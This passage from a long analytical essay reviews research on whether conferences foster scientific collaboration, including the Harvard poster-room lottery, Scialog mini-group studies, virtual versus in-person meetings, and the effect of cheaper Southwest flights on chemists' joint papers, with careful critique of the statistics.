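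Only 40 of the pairs had published together before, and by chance more of them than expected were assigned to different rooms. Earlier coauthors were almost 12 percentage points more likely than other pairs to apply together, so this raised the number of joint applications from pairs in different rooms. It probably made the effect of sharing a room look smaller than it was. Adjusting for earlier papers and other characteristics increases the estimate from 0.12 to 0.14 percentage points.

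Because rooms were assigned at random, the experiment is good evidence that being in the same room as someone can lead to a joint application. It doesn't reliably show how often this happens, so people who quote the 75 percent figure should also mention the eight pairs.

Seventeen of the 19 pairs had never published together. Some may already have known each other, since in 11 of the 19 pairs both members worked at the same hospital.

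### Same clinical area

All of the extra applications came from pairs who worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or oncology. Boudreau and colleagues published the share of such pairs in each group, which lets us work out the approximate counts.

| | Shared a room | In different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of 820 pairs (1.3%) | 9 of 2,380 pairs (0.4%) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of 5,880 pairs (0.14%) | 24 of 17,590 pairs (0.14%) |

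Sharing a room more than tripled the rate for pairs from the same area but made no difference for pairs from different areas. The article describes the increase as a rise from 0.35 to 0.94 percent, but 0.94 appears to be the regression's estimate of the additional increase, in percentage points, from a shared clinical area, not the resulting rate.

This striking pattern comes from only 20 pairs. Boudreau and colleagues also tested whether the effect of a room depended on rank, gender, hospital, campus, imaging expertise and earlier papers. Of the ten interactions, only the one for clinical area was significant. With ten tests, there is a fair chance that one will reach the 5 percent level by luck.

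Such patterns can easily change between versions of a paper. In the earlier working paper, Boudreau and colleagues also reported a larger effect for pairs that included a woman and for past coauthors, and suggested that the event had revived dormant relationships. The figure for pairs with more than one earlier joint paper depended on a single pair who shared a room and applied together. In the published version, neither the result for pairs that included a woman nor the result for past coauthors is significant at the 5 percent level.

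If the result for clinical areas is real, sharing a room mattered more for people in the same area than for people from different areas, who are least likely to have heard of each other. Boudreau and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Two neurologists may not know that they are both interested in the same scan, they can understand each other's posters quickly, and neither has to learn a new branch of medicine before starting work. In terms of the two stages of search, both kinds of pairs meet in the room, but more of the meetings within a clinical area lead to a project worth doing. This explanation based on search costs is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The team would probably have regarded a larger effect for distant pairs as evidence of search costs too.

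### Evenings and neighbouring posters

Boudreau and colleagues also tested whether people applied together more often if they had attended on the same evening or had adjacent posters, and found no significant effect of either. Both tests were weak, so they don't show that mingling in the break is useless or that position within the room doesn't matter.

The symposium had only about 400 pairs of neighbouring posters. At the usual rate for people who shared a room, one of those pairs would have applied together, or two if standing side by side doubled the rate.

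The test for evenings includes many more pairs, but the expected effect is tiny. Three quarters of the pairs who came on the same evening were in different rooms. If the eight extra pairs were the symposium's only result, sharing an evening would raise a pair's chance of applying together by an average of 0.03 percentage points. The standard error of that comparison is about the same size, by a rough calculation.

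Many participants applied with someone who had attended on a different evening and whom they had not met at the symposium. Of the 224 applications, 49 included two participants and 27 included more than two. Those applications contained at least 130 pairings, counting repeats, but only 52 pairs from the same evening applied together. Some of the people from different evenings presumably knew each other already, and others may have used the booklet.

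### Other partners and other settings

The comparison could exaggerate the net gain in joint applications because the comparison group, pairs assigned to different rooms, also attended the symposium. If a researcher applied with someone from the same room instead of someone from another room, the gap between the groups would widen without any increase in total joint applications. Boudreau and colleagues consider such competition for partners negligible, since joint applications were rare and researchers could join any number of them as co-investigators.

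A roommate is more likely to have replaced someone who wasn't at the symposium. Two thirds of the applications included only one participant, whose partners must have come from elsewhere. Many of the people who applied with a roommate would presumably have applied anyway, with a colleague from their lab. The design can't test this because every participant had roommates, so there is no group without roommates to compare total applications with.

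There is also no sign that people met better partners in their rooms. In an initial analysis, Boudreau and colleagues found no statistical difference between reviewers' scores for applications by pairs who had shared a room and by pairs who had not. Because only 18 applications came from pairs who had shared a room, the analysis could have detected only a large difference.

Boudreau and colleagues call Harvard a best case because search costs should already be low there, and they find it notable that putting people in the same room had any effect. In the working paper, they warn that all the pairs worked within a cab ride of each other and that the results may be less informative about conferences. The effect could be larger or smaller at a conference. People who come from different countries know less about each other, so meeting could help them more. But the Harvard researchers had a deadline,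 funding available and a rule that nobody could apply alone. Few conferences give people such a strong reason to act on a conversation within five weeks.

### Six years of joint papers

Lane and colleagues, a team that included four of the original researchers, examined whether the symposium led to joint research as well as joint applications. They collected the participants' publications from 2013 to 2018, leaving out 2012 to exclude work already in progress. They studied the 306 participants whose badges had recorded their conversations, which gave them 15,817 pairs of people who had attended on the same evening. The other badges had malfunctioned, but the researchers found no differences in background between the people with working badges and the whole group.

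On average, sharing a room had no detectable effect on the number of joint papers. The estimate is a fall of 0.007 papers per pair, compared with an average of 0.031, with a standard error of 0.014. The 95 percent interval includes increases of up to about 70 percent, so this result is consistent with the one for grant applications. The effect on applications also seems to have been weaker in this smaller group, since the published correlations imply that sharing a room raised a pair's chance of applying together by about 0.06 percentage points, half the original estimate.

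A later experiment also found an increase in grant proposals but no clear evidence of lasting ties. *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* (2023) evaluated week-long "Innovation Labs", which formed teams of early-career medical researchers from different disciplines. Participants reported submitting more grant proposals than the control group, but the trial found no evident effect on the size of their collaboration networks, one of its primary outcomes. Proposals may be the easiest outcome for an event to change. The participants were also already keen collaborators, which left less room for improvement.

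Lane and colleagues' main findings concern differences between pairs of participants. They measured similarity in two ways, one of which was field similarity. Coders sorted the statements that participants sent before the symposium into 24 clinical areas, and about 4 percent of statements covered two areas. Two neurologists overlap completely, a neurologist and an oncologist do not overlap, and a neurologist overlaps partially with someone whose statement covers both neurology and endocrinology.

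The other measure, intellectual similarity, uses the standard keywords that the US National Library of Medicine attaches to medical papers. Lane and colleagues counted how many keywords two people's earlier publications had in common and divided the pairs into three groups of about equal size: up to 2 shared keywords, 3 to 11, and more than 11. Two people can therefore work in the same field but have different interests, or the reverse.

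They expected moderate similarity to work best, because two people need enough in common to understand each other and see a shared project, but enough difference to learn from each other. The results for joint papers fit this prediction when similarity is measured by field. The table gives approximate numbers of pairs, calculated from the published shares, and the estimated change in joint papers per pair over six years.

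| Overlap in clinical area | Pairs | Pairs who shared a room | Effect of sharing a room | Effect of talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,520 | 3,600 | +0.01 | +0.06 |
| Partial | 300 | 80 | +0.20 | +1.17 |
| Complete | 1,990 | 530 | −0.13 | −0.98 |

Lane and colleagues emphasise the figures in the last column, which are 1.2 more papers for pairs with some overlap and 0.98 fewer for pairs in the same field. They randomised rooms rather than conversations, so they used the room as an instrument for conversation. Sharing a room led few pairs to talk, so the estimated effect of a conversation is roughly six to eight times the effect of sharing a room.

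That step assumes that sharing a room affects joint papers only through conversations. Someone who read a poster, remembered it and emailed its presenter a month later would count as not having talked. If this happened often, the figures in the last column are too large, and those for sharing a room are more reliable.

### Three hundred pairs and thirteen people

The finding for partial overlap rests on very little data. Only 1.9 percent of the 15,817 pairs, about 300, overlapped partially, and about 80 of these shared a room. Perhaps a dozen of those 80 pairs talked because they shared a room. At 0.20 additional joint papers per pair, the 80 pairs would have produced about 16 additional papers, which a single productive partnership could have written.

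The 300 pairs are also less varied than they might seem. Two people can overlap partially only if at least one of them submitted a statement covering two clinical areas. If about 4 percent of the 306 scientists did so, every one of these pairs includes at least one of roughly 13 people. People who propose projects across two branches of medicine may be unusually good at working with others, or may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Random room assignment makes it fair to compare these people's roommates with their non-roommates, but the sample is still small.

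The confidence interval, which reflects some of this uncertainty, runs from 0.2 fewer papers to 2.6 more, so the increase of 1.2 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lane and colleagues' significant result is the difference between pairs with partial overlap and pairs with complete overlap, and nearly half of that difference comes from the estimated fall among pairs in the same field.

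That fall is doubtful too. In the text, Lane and colleagues give an interval from 1.73 to 0.24 fewer papers, which excludes zero. But their main table gives a standard error of 0.62, which allows for the same person belonging to many pairs, and this implies an interval from 2.2 fewer papers to 0.2 more. The corresponding fall for sharing a room, 0.13 papers with a standard error of 0.08, is also not significant at the 5 percent level.

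A few prolific pairs could account for the fall. The 15,817 pairs wrote an average of 0.031 joint papers each, or about 490 in total, with a standard deviation of 1.004. A standard deviation that large relative to the average means that very few pairs wrote most of the papers. A joint paper picked at random would come, on average, from a pair who wrote about 32 together in the six years, so the papers are as concentrated as if 15 pairs had written all of them in equal numbers.

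A rough reconstruction from the regression suggests that about half of the 490 came from pairs in the same field, about as many as eight such prolific pairs would produce. The two members of each pair had roughly a one in four chance of sharing a room. All eight pairs would be split between rooms about one time in eleven, and sharing a room would then seem to have stopped people in the same field from writing together. Most of these pairs are probably long-standing colleagues whose joint work had nothing to do with the symposium.

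Lane and colleagues made two checks that count against this explanation. They found that the two groups had similar numbers of joint papers before 2012, and that the results held up after adjusting for each pair's characteristics. Neither check fully accounts for a handful of pairs whose output grew later. A simpler test would measure whether a pair wrote anything together, as Campos and colleagues did for political scientists, so that 50 joint papers would count the same as one.

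### Keywords, citations and competition

The results for shared interests do not depend on 13 people, because they compare three groups of about 5,000 pairs each, based on how many keywords the two people had in common. Lane and colleagues looked at whether one person later used keywords from the other's earlier papers that they had not used before. For pairs with 3 to 11 keywords in common, talking raised the share of borrowed keywords from about 4 to nearly 8 percent. This amounts to about six keywords per scientist, roughly as many as one paper carries. Talking made almost no difference to pairs with more than 11 keywords in common.

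However, the results differ between the two measures of similarity. Moderate overlap in keywords predicts borrowing but not joint papers, while partial overlap in field predicts joint papers but not a clear increase in borrowing. If moderate similarity were generally best, we would expect a more consistent pattern.

For pairs in the same field, the clearest harm was a drop in how often they cited each other. Lane and colleagues counted these citations in papers the two people had not written together. Sharing a room lowered the count by 0.4 per pair in the same field, which is statistically significant, and changed it very little for pairs in different fields. They estimate that a conversation between two people in the same field lowered the count by about three.

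Lane and colleagues write in their abstract that people in the same field cite each other "between three and seven times less" after interacting. But the figures behind this claim, 2.8 and 6.7, are differences in citation counts, not ratios. The same analysis predicts minus 2.2 citations for pairs in the same field who talked. A citation count can't be negative, so the estimate for conversations is better read as showing the direction of the effect than its size.

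Lane and colleagues attribute the fall to competition. Scientists in the same field compete for funding, for recognition and to publish first. A poster about early-stage work may reveal that someone else is pursuing the same idea, which neither scientist could have learned from published papers. Each then has a reason to set her work apart. Citing the rival would draw attention to the similarity and give the rival credit that counts towards jobs and grants.

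This argument is reasonable, and conference-goers do worry about showing unfinished work to competitors. But if competition reduced citations, the drop should appear first between people with many keywords in common, because two scientists who have published on the same narrow topics are closer rivals than two who both happen to be neurologists. Lane and colleagues found no evidence of fewer citations between such people. Citations could also fall without anyone withholding credit. Two neurologists who discovered that they were working on the same problem might sensibly choose different problems, and then they would have less reason to cite each other. The citation counts can't separate these explanations, and steering researchers toward different problems would be a useful result of the meeting.

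### Similar partners in the short and long run

Taken at face value, the two studies have opposite implications for organisers. In the five weeks after the symposium, sharing a room helped only pairs in the same clinical area. Over the next six years, sharing a room seems to have reduced joint papers by those pairs and increased them for pairs with a partial overlap.

Lane and colleagues reconcile the two by arguing that similarity matters a great deal at first and less later. With a deadline five weeks away, people choose partners they can work with immediately, who tend to have the same training. A partner from a neighbouring field may have more to offer, but the two need to meet repeatedly to learn each other's vocabulary and find a good project.

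This would explain why partly similar pairs catch up, but not why pairs in the same field wrote fewer papers than they would have without sharing a room. Lane and colleagues suggest that scientists shifted their effort towards partners with a more useful mix of skills. But the people who would otherwise have written papers together were probably colleagues who already knew each other well, and it is hard to believe that 90 minutes of posters discouraged so many of them. According to the estimates, sharing a room removed about four fifths of the joint papers that pairs in the same field would have written. If rooms work only through conversation, the one pair in eight who talked because of the room must have accounted for nearly all of that loss.

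Another of their results makes a general aversion to similar partners less likely. Among pairs in the same field, those who had applied for a grant together went on to write about 3.7 more joint papers than those who had not. The difference was about 1.3 for pairs in different fields and about 0.4 for pairs in partly overlapping fields. These differences are not effects of applying, because people chose whether to apply together, and keen partners would both apply and publish more. But the differences show that joint applications within a field often accompanied a productive partnership.

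The two studies also measure different things. A grant application is one decision, made by people who needed a partner for that grant. The count of papers includes everything two people wrote together, and long-standing partnerships account for most of it. A symposium could easily produce eight more applications within a clinical area without noticeably changing that count. So the two results probably don't conflict, because the long-run loss for similar pairs is more likely to be noise than a real effect.

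Other studies do not settle how similar good partners should be. When the political science meeting was cancelled, people seem to have lost collaborators within their own theme, which fits the short-run result, although that loss was uncertain among those sure to attend. By contrast, *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé, 2020) found that when travel became cheaper, chemists began more projects that combined knowledge and skills from different subfields. But cheaper travel makes it easier to carry out a joint project as well as to find a partner, and projects that combine different skills may need more visits. The Harvard lottery changed only the first meeting, and in its cleanest result, the people who gained from that meeting already worked on the same part of medicine.

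## Amount of contact and small groups at the Scialog conferences

At the Harvard symposium, each room held 30 or 40 people and their posters, and most pairs who shared a room never talked. Organisers can control contact more closely by deciding who talks to whom, for how long and in how small a group. If more contact produces more collaboration, people assigned to spend the most time together in the smallest groups should team up most often. Some of the most detailed data on this come from Scialog, a series of conferences that the Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA), an American non-profit funder, has organised since 2010.

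### Topical groups and mini groups

Each Scialog brings together about 50 early-career scientists, known as fellows, and around ten senior scientists for three days. The fellows spend most of their time in discussion groups that RCSA assigns in advance. In topical groups, about ten fellows discuss a research question for 75 minutes. In mini groups, three or four fellows talk for half an hour and are asked to discuss what it would look like to work together, according to RCSA's *The Science of Scialog* (2022).

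According to RCSA's guide *What to Expect at Scialog*, fellows form teams on Saturday afternoon of two or three people who have never collaborated. By 6:30 the next morning, each team submits a two-page proposal for a year of funding. Nobody can join more than two teams. In one 2025 round, RCSA and two other foundations funded seven teams through 18 individual awards of $60,000 each (RCSA, 2025).

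*Dynamics of social interaction* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) analysed the first conference in each of four Scialog series, so none of the fellows had attended an earlier one in the same series. The research team included three RCSA staff members. The four conferences had 254 participants, including 211 fellows. The approximate numbers of collaborating pairs in the table are calculated from the published percentages. Familiarity runs from 0 (neither person knew of the other's research) to 6 (both reported having collaborated).

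| Conference | Fellows | Proposals (funded) | Pairs who wrote a proposal together | Average familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules Come to Life, 2015 | 52 | 20 (5) | 46 | 0.91 |
| Time Domain Astrophysics, 2015 | 49 | 30 (6) | 51 | 2.1 |
| Advanced Energy Storage, 2017 | 60 | 35 (6) | 74 | 0.76 |
| Chemical Machinery of the Cell, 2018 | 50 | 24 (8) | 56 | 0.43 |

Zajdela and colleagues count 4,897 possible pairs of fellows, but this total seems to include an error. They list 1,170 pairs for the energy conference, whose 60 fellows would form 1,770. Correcting this lowers the share of pairs who wrote a proposal together from 4.6 percent to about 4.1 percent. Either figure is more than twenty times the rate at the Harvard symposium.

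### 63 percent more contact

To measure contact, the researchers assumed that everyone in a session speaks for the same amount of time. In a session of T minutes with N people, any two of them then speak for a combined 2T/N minutes, which the researchers call effective interaction. Each pair gets 15 effective minutes in a half-hour mini group of four and 12.5 in a 75-minute topical session with 12 people.

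Pairs who wrote a proposal together had about seven and a half minutes (63 percent) more effective interaction than pairs who didn't, which implies averages of roughly 19 and 12 minutes. The difference was statistically significant at every conference except the astrophysics one (p = 0.063), where the fellows already knew each other best.

Fellows didn't choose their groups, so the difference can't simply reflect people spending more time with those they already wanted to work with. But RCSA mostly assigned fellows to topical groups on subjects they had rated highly. Two fellows with the same interests would therefore attend more sessions together, and they would also be more likely to write a proposal together even if the sessions had no effect.

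The conference rules may also explain a little of the difference. Former collaborators could not submit a proposal together, and RCSA kept them out of each other's mini groups. These pairs would have had little contact and no joint proposals even if contact had no effect, so including them in the comparison would have widened the difference. They made up between 1.5 and 11.7 percent of pairs at the four conferences, too few to explain most of it.

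### 2,500 schedules that RCSA could have used

For a better test, Zajdela and colleagues used schedules that RCSA could have chosen for one of the conferences but didn't. RCSA created its groups with simulated annealing, a search method that changes a solution step by step and mostly keeps the changes that improve its score. Schedules scored well if they mixed disciplines, research methods and genders, and if the same people did not keep meeting. Many schedules had almost the same score, and RCSA picked one of them. Zajdela and colleagues took the 50 best alternatives for the topical groups and the 50 best for the mini groups, and combined them into 2,500 possible schedules.

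If sharing a mini group made no difference, the same pairs would have written proposals together under any schedule, so there would be no reason to expect the real schedule to have given them an unusually large amount of time together. The researchers therefore calculated how much contact all the pairs who collaborated would have had under each alternative schedule.

The real schedule gave these pairs more contact than over 99 percent of the alternatives. The alternatives that gave them at least as much contact all had the same mini groups as the real schedule but different topical groups. This is evidence that mini groups affect who works together, but it doesn't show that topical groups do.

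If RCSA was equally likely to choose any of the schedules, a result this extreme would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. Zajdela and colleagues report a significance level of 1 in 100,000, but their test treats the 2,500 schedules as independent observations, even though the conference took place only once. Generating more alternative schedules would make the result look more significant without adding evidence about the fellows.

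The 1 in 100 figure also depends on how RCSA chose the schedule. *Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, states that the assignments were not random and that the organisers chose among similar schedules "based on other criteria". If they preferred a schedule because it put promising partners together, it would stand out even if the mini groups had no effect. They probably couldn't have done this very well, because they would have had to predict which of hundreds of pairings between strangers would work. Still, choosing the schedule by lottery would have removed the doubt, as a lottery did at Harvard.

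### The effect of sharing a mini group

Zajdela and colleagues estimated the size of the effect from 984 pairs of fellows in which neither knew of the other's research. The odds of collaborating were 0.15 (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.21) for pairs who shared a mini group, and 0.017 (0.0085 to 0.028) for pairs who didn't but would have under at least one alternative schedule. The researchers conclude that sharing a mini group multiplied a pair's chance of collaborating by 8.7.

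Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so odds of 0.15 mean a 13 percent chance. The researchers seem to use "odds" to mean probability, which would make the chance 15 percent. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

They don't report how many pairs these figures are based on, but the confidence intervals are consistent with roughly the following counts: under 200 pairs who shared a mini group, of whom 25 to 30 collaborated, and about 700 pairs who didn't share one, of whom about 12 collaborated. This is much firmer evidence than the eight extra pairs at Harvard. But as with the pairs of political scientists, intervals that treat the pairs as independent are too narrow.

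The comparison also gives equal weight to pairs with very different chances of sharing a mini group. The search may have put some pairs together in most of the 50 alternatives because they suited its criteria, and others in only one. If those criteria also affect whether two people make good partners, part of the 8.7 is due to the criteria rather than to sharing a mini group. Comparing pairs that the search put together equally often would fix this, and RCSA has the schedules to do it.

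In a press release about the result, *Are conferences worth the time and money?*, Northwestern University claimed that people who interacted in small groups were eight times more likely to form collaborations than "those who did not join small-group discussions". But the study compared pairs of fellows who were in the same mini group with pairs who were in different ones. It had no group of fellows who skipped the small groups. The university also answered yes to the question in the release's title, although the researchers did not compare attending a Scialog with not attending.

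### Different partners or more partners

Almost everyone at a Scialog teams up with someone. RCSA's *Virtual vs. In-Person Conferences?* (2025) reports that, on average, 88 percent of participants at the in-person meetings it covers submitted a proposal. At one 2025 meeting, 96 percent of fellows helped write one (RCSA, 2025). Since nobody can join more than two teams, a fellow who teams up with someone from her mini group can join at most one other team. The mini groups may therefore mainly change who works with whom.

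This kind of displacement was probably negligible between rooms at Harvard, but it could account for much of the measured effect here. Overall, about 4 percent of the pairs of strangers collaborated. Suppose the same number would have collaborated without mini groups, spread evenly among all the pairs. Then sharing a mini group raised a pair's chance from 4 to 15 percent, while not sharing one lowered it from 4 to 1.7 percent. The effect on pairs who shared a group would be closer to fourfold than ninefold, and the mini groups would have produced no additional collaborations.

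That is the extreme case, and the true effect is probably somewhere in between. Even in the extreme case, RCSA may be getting what it wants, since it aims to bring together people from different disciplines who would not otherwise have met.

### A model of how contact turns into collaboration

Zajdela and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how a pair's chance of collaborating changes during a conference. The simplest version is

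dP/dt = S·(I/Iₘₐₓ)·(1 − P) − W·P·(1 − I/Iₘₐₓ)

P is the probability that the pair will collaborate, and dP/dt is how fast it changes. I is the current intensity of their contact, and Iₘₐₓ is the maximum, reached in a one-on-one conversation. The constants S and W determine how quickly contact raises P and how quickly its absence lowers P. The first term raises P while the two are in contact, by less and less as P approaches 1. The second term lowers P, most strongly when they have no contact.

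For example, suppose S and W are both 1 per hour and two strangers join a mini group of four, where the intensity is half its maximum. After half an hour, their chance of collaborating has risen from zero to about 20 percent. Once the session ends, only the second term is left, and three hours later their chance has fallen to about 1 percent. With these values, a good conversation on Friday would make almost no difference by Saturday afternoon.

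The researchers therefore added a memory state. In this nonlinear version, a pair's probability can settle at a low level or a higher "memory" level, like a ball that can rest in either of two hollows with a ridge between them. Contact lowers the ridge, and above a critical intensity of contact, the ridge disappears and the probability climbs towards the higher level. If it has climbed far enough when the session ends, it settles at the memory level instead of falling back. In the paper's illustration, the two levels are 10 and 60 percent, and without contact the ridge is at 35 percent.

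In the nonlinear model, how organisers divide up the time matters, because two pairs can have the same total contact but different chances of collaborating. If the critical intensity is between those of a mini group and a topical group, half an hour with three people could create a lasting connection that several hours with eleven people would not.

The nonlinear model fitted the data better than seven alternatives at all four conferences, on a measure that penalises extra parameters. At the astrophysics conference, it fitted only slightly better than the second-best model, which used only how well people knew each other beforehand. The researchers fitted the model separately to each conference and checked it against the same pairs, so they have not yet tested whether it can predict the teams at a new conference.

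The model could also fit well for reasons other than intensity. The mini groups were smaller than the topical groups, but RCSA also put strangers in them and asked them to discuss a joint project. Andrew Feig, an RCSA programme director and coauthor of the study, considers that prompt important and contrasts it with telling people to "go sit and have coffee". The model attributes any effect of the prompt to group size. RCSA could separate the two effects by giving the prompt to only some of the mini groups.

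### Longer contact and groups of three

We also can't tell from these conferences whether a second half-hour with the same person would help, because RCSA never put the same two fellows in more than one mini group. The evidence supports some close contact, but it doesn't show that more of it leads to more collaboration.

*Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (Zajdela and Landry, 2026) is a later analysis of the same four conferences. It looks at groups of three, because many proposals have three authors, and compares 52 trios who wrote a proposal together with nearly 114,000 possible trios who did not. In some trios, all three members had been in one discussion group at the same time. In others, the members had met only in separate pairs, or only some of them had met.

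Time spent together as a group of three had the strongest association with forming a team. Half an hour in such a group was associated with 22 times higher odds, compared with 2.4 times higher odds for half an hour between just one pair in the trio. But a trio with no contact had about a one in 20,000 chance of forming a team, so a 22-fold increase raises that to only about one in 900.

Zajdela and Landry point out that these results are not causal evidence, since they did not repeat the test with alternative schedules. They also leave open whether more time together stops helping beyond some point. And they assume that half an hour in a group of three is worth the same as an hour and a half in a group of nine, so their results can't show that it is.

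Neither analysis captures the content of conversations, which may also matter. In *The power of social talk*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025) followed 30 researchers on a 15-day training programme in mobile health, who reported whom they had talked to and how helpful it was. Helpful small talk predicted further conversations across disciplines. This gives some reason to think that coffee breaks are useful, but people chose whom to chat with, and the study measured later conversations rather than joint work.

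### Proposals and papers

A Scialog proposal is a very early sign of collaboration. The fellows write it overnight at the event, with money on offer, and must choose someone new to work with. These conditions make a person from Friday's mini group a convenient choice. Zajdela and colleagues caution that chance meetings at an ordinary conference may work differently.

There is no sign that contact led to better proposals either. In a footnote to the earlier version, Zajdela and colleagues report that neither interaction nor familiarity had a significant effect on whether a proposal won funding. Only 25 of the 109 proposals were funded, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

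No published study seems to have followed the teams to see whether they later published together. In 2022, RCSA was already tracking fellows' publications and later grants, and Feig mentioned that some fellows published together even without Scialog funding, but he gave no numbers. By January 2025, the data included papers that attendees and teams had written after the conferences. RCSA's article from that month describes a newer study of nine Scialogs, some of them online, with 573 participants. That study again linked time in small groups to forming a team, but the article gives no results for publications.

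The Harvard lottery and the Innovation Labs trial give some reason for caution, since both led to more proposals but no clear lasting collaboration. Scialog's effect could last longer, since its mini groups are far more intensive than a poster session and its winners receive money to start work.

That money makes the follow-up harder, because funded teams would be likely to publish together however they had met. Fellows also meet again at later conferences in the same series. The fairest test would compare all pairs of strangers who shared a mini group at their first conference with all those who might have shared one under another schedule, whether or not they wrote a proposal. If the pairs who shared a group had written more papers together five years later, it would be much clearer that half an hour of conversation can start a lasting collaboration.

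## Physical presence compared with meeting online

A conference gives people a list of others who work on similar problems, a schedule that brings them together and a reason to start talking. Organisers can provide all of this online. Meeting in person adds shared meals, body language, chance encounters and a few days away from other duties.

In the Harvard lottery, everyone got the same booklet, so the booklet can't explain why people who had shared a room still seem to have applied together more often. But sharing a room gave people both a scheduled conversation and physical presence. To separate the two effects, we need meetings where people have scheduled conversations without being in the same place. RCSA held several of these after the pandemic forced it to move Scialog online in 2020.

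### Scialog in person and online

In *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024), Emma Zajdela, Daniel Abrams and coauthors from RCSA compared four in-person Scialogs with five virtual ones. The participants formed more than 12,000 pairs. The researchers had data on who had shared discussion groups, who had written proposals together and how well participants knew one another before and after the event.

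Both online and in person, people who spent more time together in assigned groups were more likely to form a team, particularly if the groups were small. The researchers conclude that the groups caused some of these teams to form in both formats. On average, 80 percent of participants at the virtual conferences submitted a proposal, compared with 88 percent in person. But the virtual conferences were only about half as effective at building a community, according to RCSA. People who met in person got to know a larger share of the other attendees (Northwestern Engineering, *Study Reveals Why In-Person Conferences Still Matter in a Virtual World*, 2025).

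The similar result for teams is less informative than it sounds. Scialog fellows need a new partner to apply for funding, so we would expect most of them to team up with the best partner they had met, even if online conversations were much worse than in-person ones. The result shows that strangers can agree on a short proposal without meeting in person, but not whether they chose equally good partners or worked together for as long.

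The researchers also studied three March Meetings of the American Physical Society, which draw around 10,000 people each. In the publication records of more than 250,000 pairs who had spoken in sessions there, they again found similar team formation in person and online. This may be because speaking at the same huge meeting rarely leads to a joint paper in either format, so meeting online could not reduce collaboration much. RCSA also reports that the Scialogs were much more effective than the March Meetings at starting collaborations. But some of that difference probably comes from counting proposals at the Scialogs and papers at the March Meetings, since it is much easier to write a proposal within days than to publish a paper.

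### Why assigned groups mattered more online

Time in assigned groups had a significantly larger effect on team formation online than in person. This could be true even if online groups were less likely to produce teams. For example, 15 percent of pairs who share a small group at an in-person conference might form a team, compared with 5 percent of other pairs, some of whom meet at dinner. Online, the figures might be 12 and 2 percent. Sharing a group would then multiply a pair's chance of forming a team by six online and by three in person.

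Richard Wiener, who led the creation of Scialog, explains the result in much the same way. Online participants had fewer chances to meet informally, so the assigned groups accounted for more of their contact. RCSA tried to replace meals with a virtual happy hour, but people were tired after a day of video calls and fewer came. But when people meet informally, they may choose to sit with others like themselves. Zajdela suggests that this may happen less at virtual conferences, which could therefore produce more diverse teams.

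In 2022, Northwestern University announced that "it doesn't matter whether the conference is in person or virtual". The preprint released with the announcement could not support the claim, because Zajdela and colleagues used data from only four in-person conferences and left the comparison with virtual ones to future reports. The evidence probably came from a conference talk the same month, *The Physics of Team Formation*, whose abstract mentions 12 in-person and six virtual meetings.

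The later paper doesn't really contradict the announcement about teams, since the researchers still found that assigned groups help determine who teams up with whom in either format. They reached a more favourable conclusion about meeting in person because they also measured how many people got to know each other. The formats differ little in the proposals written that week, but anyone hoping for collaborations years later has more reason to care about the wider circle of acquaintances made in person.

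### Other changes during the pandemic

All the virtual Scialogs in the data took place during the pandemic and all the in-person ones before it, so the two sets differed in more than format. RCSA held its first fully online Scialog in autumn 2020 and did not return to in-person meetings until spring 2022. Alternative schedules can help show whether the groups mattered within a conference, but they can't show what would have happened if a virtual conference had been held in person.

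The pandemic could have biased the comparison in either direction. Wiener recalls a general malaise that made it harder to keep people engaged, which would make virtual conferences look worse than they are. But scientists who couldn't travel had fewer other ways to find partners, so they may have put more effort into the one event that offered them money.

RCSA also shortened the virtual conferences from three days to two and gave teams a week afterwards to write their proposals, instead of one night. The extra writing time probably raised the number of proposals, but the shorter schedule gave people less time to get to know each other. If people make new acquaintances at a steady rate, losing one of the three days would cut the number they make by a third, which would explain much of the gap in community building.

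RCSA made these changes to limit online fatigue, so someone choosing between the formats could reasonably count them as part of meeting online. But the changes make it harder to isolate the effect of physical presence. With only nine conferences on different scientific topics, the researchers could not adjust for all of these differences.

### Cheaper flights and more joint papers

Air fares provide evidence from before the pandemic. In *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé used the expansion of Southwest Airlines, an American low-cost carrier, as a natural experiment. When Southwest began flying a route, average fares fell by 17 to 19 percent and passenger numbers rose by more than half. The distance people had to fly and the share of direct flights did not change.

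The economists studied 758 pairs of American chemistry professors who worked at least 200 miles apart and wrote at least one paper together during the years studied. Southwest connected their universities at different times between 1994 and 2011, which allowed a difference-in-differences comparison with pairs whose route opened in another year. They used the equation

E[Yᵢⱼₜ] = exp(β·Afterᵢⱼₜ + μₜ + γᵢⱼ)

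Y is the number of papers that professors i and j published together in year t, and After is 1 once Southwest has opened the route. The term μ accounts for factors common to all pairs in a given year, and γ accounts for each pair's own tendency to write together. The estimate of β is 0.505, which means cheaper flights raised the number of joint papers by about 66 percent (e^0.505 ≈ 1.66), with a confidence interval of roughly 30 to 110 percent.

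The average pair published only 0.11 joint papers a year, so the increase is about one extra paper per pair every fifteen to twenty years.

Southwest may have chosen growing cities, where universities were expanding too. But Catalini and colleagues found no rise in collaboration just before the flights began, and the estimate hardly changed when they adjusted for research budgets. They also found no effect on routes that Southwest abandoned within two years. This last check is weak because it includes only 171 pairs and its margin of error allows for an increase of nearly 50 percent.

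A comparison of 48,274 pairs of American urban regions gives a smaller effect for chemistry, about 17 percent, and effects of about 15 percent for physics, 27 percent for engineering and 64 percent for biology. The regional figure is probably a better guide to the total extra work in chemistry, because the main sample contains only professors who wrote together at some point. However, the economists found a similar effect to the original when they added a random sample of pairs who never collaborated, so the choice of sample may not fully explain why the regional figure is smaller.

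### Who gained from the flights

The largest increase, about 137 percent, was among pairs in which both chemists were more productive than their departmental colleagues. The increase was about 76 percent when only one chemist was more productive, and 26 percent and not statistically significant when neither was. This makes sense if strong researchers in weaker departments have the most to gain from a distant partner. The increase was also larger for younger scientists and for pairs who lived farther apart.

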